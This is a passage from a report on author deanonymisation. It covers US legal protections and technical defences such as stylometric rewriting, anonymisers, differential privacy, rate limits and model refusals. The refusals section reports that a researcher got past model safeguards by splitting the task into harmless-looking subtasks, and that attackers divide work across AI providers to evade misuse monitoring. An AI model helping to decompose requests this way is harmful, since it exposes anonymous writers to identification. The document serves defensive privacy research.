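The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but reading what somebody has published publicly is not normally a search. Under the mosaic theory, many small observations that are harmless individually can together amount to a search. A federal appeals court adopted the theory in 2010, in a case where police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for a month. Each trip was visible from the street, but the full month revealed a pattern of life that no passer-by could have observed. The Supreme Court decided the same case on narrower grounds in 2012, although five justices showed sympathy for the theory. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that police generally need a warrant to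 obtain a week or more of a phone's location records.

The posts about the ferry, the bins and the power cut look like the same kind of mosaic, since no single post disclosed the district. But the Supreme Court stressed in *Carpenter* that a phone records its location without any deliberate act by its owner, whereas the owner of the kettle_and_tern account chose to write every post. The account's owner could answer that choosing to complain about the bins is not choosing to publish a home address. That would be a large but reasonable extension of the theory, because a court would have to treat reading public posts as a search.

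The idea of practical obscurity comes from a 1989 Supreme Court case in which journalists asked for the FBI's compiled criminal record of a private citizen. The court held that a file that gathers scattered public records threatens privacy in a way that the separate records do not, and allowed the FBI to withhold the file. The ruling would help the nurse if a reporter asked for the hospital's file, but it would not stop the hospital from compiling one, because the case was about releasing records.

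The Privacy Act of 1974 is a closer fit. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute authorises the records or they are for legitimate law enforcement. A file on a nurse's complaints about staffing would probably break this rule. The Act doesn't cover the visa holders in the State Department's programme.

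The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, and it limits how far a public employer can punish staff who speak as citizens on matters of public concern. Many courts require anyone seeking the name behind an anonymous account to show evidence of a real legal claim, and to try to notify the account's owner, before a platform has to reveal it. In 2017, CBP ordered Twitter to identify the person behind an account critical of the administration's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and CBP withdrew the order the next day.

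An agency that identifies an account's owner from public posts bypasses this process. It sends the platform no order, so the platform has nothing to contest and the owner receives no notice. The nurse might learn about the search only when a manager calls a meeting, or might never learn why somebody else got a promotion.

Secrecy also makes it hard to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs complained only that the programme existed and discouraged them from speaking. The government relied on that decision against the unions and contrasted it with an April 2026 Supreme Court ruling, in which an organisation under a specific investigation had stronger grounds to complain of a chilling effect. A nurse who can prove that the hospital picked out kettle_and_tern would be in a similar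 position to that organisation. The other 39 would first have to find out that the hospital had read their emails to rule them out.

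## Defences: rewriting, deleting, platform limits and model refusals

Legal protection mostly begins after somebody has identified an account's owner. Preventing identification means removing what it depends on, such as the owner's habits of wording, the facts in the posts, the connections between posts, or easy access to all the posts.

### Changing the wording

In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt published an experiment in which volunteers tried to hide their writing style. The volunteers were not professional writers and spent little time on it, yet the authorship recognition programs of the day did no better than random guessing on their texts. The researchers also tried machine translation as an automatic disguise, but it did not work.

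Few people could disguise their writing style over years of posts, so later researchers automated the process. In 2017 Georgi Karadzhov and colleagues proposed pushing a text's measurable features towards the average. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes two newer programs. KiP trains a language model with rewards for hiding the writer's style while keeping the text fluent and its meaning intact. JAMDEC picks out a text's keywords, uses a small model to write many versions around them, and filters the results.

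Anyone can now ask a chatbot to disguise their writing style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text in their study, except the ICML reviews, to make the style harder to identify while keeping the content. They made two rewrites of each text, then asked two models who had written the original, again without giving them a candidate list or web access. The table gives the share of authors named correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

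| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Published journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

Opus 5.5 lost more than three fifths of its successes on private reviews but only a tenth on papers. That fits the earlier finding that a paper's topic often identifies its authors but hardly helps identify its reviewers. Rewriting a post without changing its content leaves the topic intact. Kettle_and_tern's fifth post might become "I counted fourteen redshank near the slipway, my highest total since moving here." This version removes the two dots and restores the missing capital, but it keeps the bird, the count, the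 slipway and the recent move.

Famous writers gain least from rewriting. Opus 5.5 correctly named the writer of 32 of the 34 stories by people it rated as very familiar, and still named the writer of 27.5 on average after the stories were rewritten. Desai and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewrites. Fable 5.2 had named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5 from the original text, so the 10.4% figure is probably too low for the strongest model.

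Having a model write the whole text may hide the author better, since the models rarely named the reviewer for journal reviews that a detector had classed as AI-written. But reviewers who rely heavily on AI may also be less well known, which would make them harder to name. An account full of machine-written posts could also look like a bot, and its owner would lose the voice that readers followed it for.

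### Removing the clues

Older anonymising software looks for names and patterns such as phone numbers. It misses clues that depend on context, as *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) points out. Staab and colleagues, who had measured how well language models infer private attributes, designed an anonymiser that uses two models. One rewrites the text, the other tries to infer the author's attributes from the result, and the first then revises whatever made the inference possible.

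If a post mentions a cancelled ferry, the attacking model might guess that the user lives in a harbour town. The rewriting model could then change "ferry" to "transport", and the attacking model would guess again. Unlike a paraphrase, this edit removes information, including what neighbours waiting for the same ferry wanted to know.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) applies a similar idea to authorship. An agent explains how it identified an article's author, and a model uses that explanation to decide what to rewrite.

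These anonymisers usually need a strong model, so users have to send their unedited posts to the company that runs it. *GRASP* (2026) describes training one small model to rewrite a text, guess the author's attributes and judge whether the meaning is preserved, all on the user's own computer. But according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), small local models can ruin a text when they run the usual cycle of attack and revision, because the cycle has no step for comparing the benefit of another edit with the damage.

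Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, argue that altering clues is not enough, since a model can often infer the answer from what is left. They combined word-by-word anonymising with text tuned to make a model refuse the task. Attribute inference by open-source models fell from around 50% to below 5%. Part of that protection depends on the attacker's model refusing, and an attacker can switch models or edit the text first.

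### Protecting a whole account

Hiding who wrote a single post is easier than hiding who wrote 16. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program ranked the correct Reddit author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time when given one unmodified comment and 93% of the time when given 16. Most rewriting tools handle each post separately, so they can leave the same subtle writing habit in all of them.

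Ma and colleagues chose the rewrites of an account's posts together. Their program reduces each post to an abstract of its meaning, has a language model write several new versions, and discards the half closest in style to the original. It then picks the combination of versions that makes two sets of posts by one account look unlike each other and more like other people's.

The test used 250 Reddit accounts, with LUAR as the attacker. With one post per set, the attacker put the right account in its top eight 2.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With 16 posts, the attacker's mean reciprocal rank was 0.40, compared with 0.55 on JAMDEC's rewrites and 0.93 on KiP's. A score of 0.40 is roughly what the attacker would get if the right account always ranked second or third, so the protection at 16 posts is still weak. A platform has far more than 250 accounts, which would make the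 attack harder.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that topics, events and preferences can remain in the rewritten posts, and that very short tweets contain too little text for the program to work with. An account made to resemble its neighbours could also be mistaken for one of them. The method suits a dataset that researchers are about to release better than a live account, whose earlier posts are already public.

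Defences have worked less well on chatbot conversations. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* reports that two rewriting tools had a negligible effect on re-identification. One pushed every message towards formal wording and the active voice. The other replaced names with placeholders and removed signatures, emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. The attacker compared embeddings of whole conversations, so a programmer who kept asking about the same project probably remained easy to recognise. A third defence, which added text meant to mislead the embedding model about a conversation's topic, made conversations harder to group by author but did not meaningfully reduce the share of users identified.

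### Separate accounts, fewer posts and deletion

If the owner of kettle_and_tern moved the baking posts to a second account, an attacker could no longer use the combination of wards, waders and bread. But the owner's wording and posting hours would stay the same, and a single mention of Gerald in each account would connect them. The results of Lermen and colleagues suggest that the protection depends on how strictly the owner separates subjects. At 99% precision, their attack linked more than a third of Reddit accounts that were split by time and kept all their subjects, but only 2.8% of accounts when it had only opinions about films to work with.

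Posting less reduces every signal, but an account's owner would have to post very little. In Ma and colleagues' test, eight unmodified posts were enough for the attacker to put the right account in its top eight every time. Starting a new account every few posts would keep each history short, but the owner would lose the reputation and friendships that made a lasting username worth having.

Deleting a post removes it from the live site, so a person or an agent searching there can't find it, but copies may survive in archives such as Pushshift. Desai and colleagues add that deletion can't remove anything from a model that has already trained on the post. Training adjusts numbers that the model also uses for everything else it has learned, so there is no separate entry for kettle_and_tern that a company could erase. Deleting old posts might keep them out of future models, but only if the company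 collects its data again instead of reusing an earlier copy.

Deleting one regretted post may not stop a model from linking it to its owner. The ICML reviews were never public, yet Fable 5.2 identified who wrote more than half of them from what it had learned elsewhere. A model could attribute a screenshot of a deleted post in the same way if the owner had written enough under the same username.

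### Guarantees that can be proved

Privacy researchers have tried to replace trial and error with mathematical definitions of privacy. A table is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their combination of identifying details with at least k − 1 others. A hospital could publish staff records with k = 5 by replacing ages with ten-year bands and streets with districts until at least five people share each combination that appears.

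Blurring details until several records match works when the publisher knows which columns could identify someone. Posting histories have no such columns, and a bird's leg flag or the name of a sourdough starter can be as revealing as a street. The number of possible combinations also grows too fast. Twenty independent yes/no facts allow 1,048,576 combinations, enough for every user on a platform of a million to have a different one, and AutoProfiler made an average of 86 inferences per Reddit user. Blurring the details until five accounts matched on all of them would remove most of what makes the posts worth reading.

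Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a published result by adding randomness. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, study the local form, in which people randomise their own text before sending it. A rewriting method M satisfies the definition if, for any two input texts x and y and any output z:

> Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) = z] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than about 1.1 times as likely from one text as from another. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times.

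The definition suits a survey, where random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in the total, but a post has to make sense by itself. Since x and y can be any two texts, a small ε means that the post about redshank and the repost about the pay ballot must produce any given output with almost equal probability, so no reader could learn from the output that anyone had seen a redshank. A large ε preserves the message, but also clues to its author. The budgets for separate posts also add up, so a hundred posts with ε = 1 each have a combined limit of ε = 100.

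Li and colleagues show how different methods rewrite a short review that begins "I've only used it once and it helped!" With ε = 1,000, one method returned the review almost unchanged, another reduced it to "I have used it", and a third produced a string of unrelated words. With ε = 10, one returned nothing and another wrote "I am being used by Asos". The same ε can therefore give very different degrees of protection. They propose comparing methods by how often an attacker can pick the original text out of a set of candidates.

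Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *With Privacy, Size Matters*, measured the drawbacks of rewriting on larger collections. They trained one classifier to sort news articles into four topics and another, acting as the attacker, to recognise which of 50 prolific Yelp reviewers had written a review. They trained some versions of the attacker on the original reviews and others on rewritten ones, as a well-informed attacker would.

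| Rewriter and setting | News topic right | Author right, trained on originals | Author right, trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 94.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Word by word, strictest | 91.8% | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| Word by word, loosest | 93.9% | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| Token by token, strictest | 92.3% | 21.0% | 19.6% |
| Whole document, strictest | 57.7% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Whole document, loosest | 87.6% | 11.5% | 21.9% |

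The settings use different units of ε, so each row is best compared with the first. The token-by-token method did well on an easy test, recognising one of four news topics. An article can still be recognised as sport after the score is gone. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 84.9% with that method and to 66.4% with the strictest whole-document setting. That setting has an ε of 500, which makes e^ε a 218-digit number. The formal limit is meaningless at that size, and in practice the protection came from damage to the text.

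Attackers became more accurate with more data even when the reviews were rewritten, though the rewriting slowed the improvement. A classifier trained on word-by-word rewrites at the middle setting recognised 6% of authors with a tenth of the Yelp reviews and 45% with all of them. On the original reviews, accuracy rose from 8% to 63.5% with the same increase in data.

A less damaging option is to randomise only the risky phrases. *DP-IPI* (2026) describes this for hospital admission notes whose direct identifiers have already been removed. Rewriting only the indirect clues left the notes about as useful as before, whereas rewriting the whole text made them less useful as the privacy budget tightened. The privacy guarantee can cover only the phrases that the software detects. Detection may be manageable in admission notes, which have a predictable form, but it would be much harder in social-media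 posts, which vary widely in subject and form.

### Limits on bulk access

Platforms can make it harder to collect a candidate pool. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outsiders can request user data, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports. They also suggest that platforms reconsider making data public for uses such as training language models. Of their suggestions, only this last one would reduce the personal information that future models memorise.

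Rate limits hinder mass linking much more than the pursuit of a particular person. If a platform lets each customer download 100 posting histories an hour, collecting a million would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, though someone with 50 customer accounts could do it in a little over eight days. A stalker who already has a target account in mind needs only one download. Rate limits also do nothing about copies that governments, data brokers or AI companies already hold.

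Platform limits also hurt people who use the data to protect others. Egele and colleagues needed a tenth of all tweets to show that COMPA could find hijacked accounts. Ma and colleagues tested their defence on 103,587 posts about poverty and financial hardship, collected through Reddit's official interface. They plan to share the posts only with verified researchers who agree not to re-identify anyone or pass the data on. Platforms could adopt similar conditions, but would need a way to decide who counts as a researcher.

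### Refusals and misuse monitoring

AI companies can train models to refuse to name authors, but models rarely refuse now. In Desai and colleagues' study, the two Claude models refused most often, but still for fewer than 2% of documents.

The refusal rate depends heavily on how the request is sent. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface the study used, but for 323 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Desai and colleagues conclude that developers could already make their models refuse more often. In a follow-up with 500 comments and two versions of the request, about 95% of the refusals through Claude Code cited the danger of naming the wrong person, and fewer than one in ten mentioned privacy. The risk of misidentification becomes a weaker reason to refuse as models get more accurate, although a correct name can harm a comment's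 author more than a wrong one.

The main objection to relying on model refusals is that an attacker never has to ask for a name. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* reports that models typically rejected only explicit requests to deanonymise someone. Lermen and colleagues' attack summarises profiles, computes embeddings and ranks candidates, all routine tasks for companies. In their test on split Reddit accounts, the summarising model refused to process 83 users because of inappropriate content. In the earlier attack on the scientists' interviews, Tianshi Li got past safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks.

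AI companies can look for suspicious patterns across requests, such as a customer who summarises thousands of strangers' histories and then compares them in pairs, but a recruiter or a moderator searching for banned users might do much the same. An attacker can also divide the work between companies. Lermen and colleagues' LinkedIn attack used embeddings from Google, a first selection by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and a final check by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so each company handled only part of it. Nobody monitors a downloaded model on the attacker's own computer, and the downloadable models that Wen and Li tested could already name some interviewees from memory. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about AI companies' ability to block such attacks.

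The table lists what each defence removes and what researchers measured. The tests used different texts and attackers, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Signal removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by AI | Wording and punctuation | Desai and colleagues: Opus 5.5 named 10.4% of Reddit authors instead of 16.8%, and 15.6% of private reviewers instead of 41.2% |
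| Anonymising plus text that makes models decline | Clues to personal attributes | Yan and colleagues: inference by open-source models fell from around 50% to below 5% |
| Rewriting an account's posts jointly | Habits repeated across posts | Ma and colleagues: with 16 posts, mean reciprocal rank of 0.40, against 0.93 for KiP |
| Separate accounts | Combination of communities and subjects | Lermen and colleagues: still linked more than a third of accounts split by time and 2.8% of film accounts, at 99% precision |
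| Posting less | Amount of evidence of every kind | Cited by Ma and colleagues: right author in the top eight 2% of the time with one comment, 93% with 16 |
| Deleting posts | Copies on the live site | Not measured; archives and trained models are unaffected |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest whole-document setting | Wording and much of the meaning | Meisenbacher and Matthes: authors recognised fell from 63.5% to 8.6%, news topics from 94.5% to 57.7% |
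| Limits on bulk access | Supply of candidate accounts | Not measured |
| Model refusals | Help from the model | Desai and colleagues: under 2% of documents, but 26% of Reddit comments through Claude Code |
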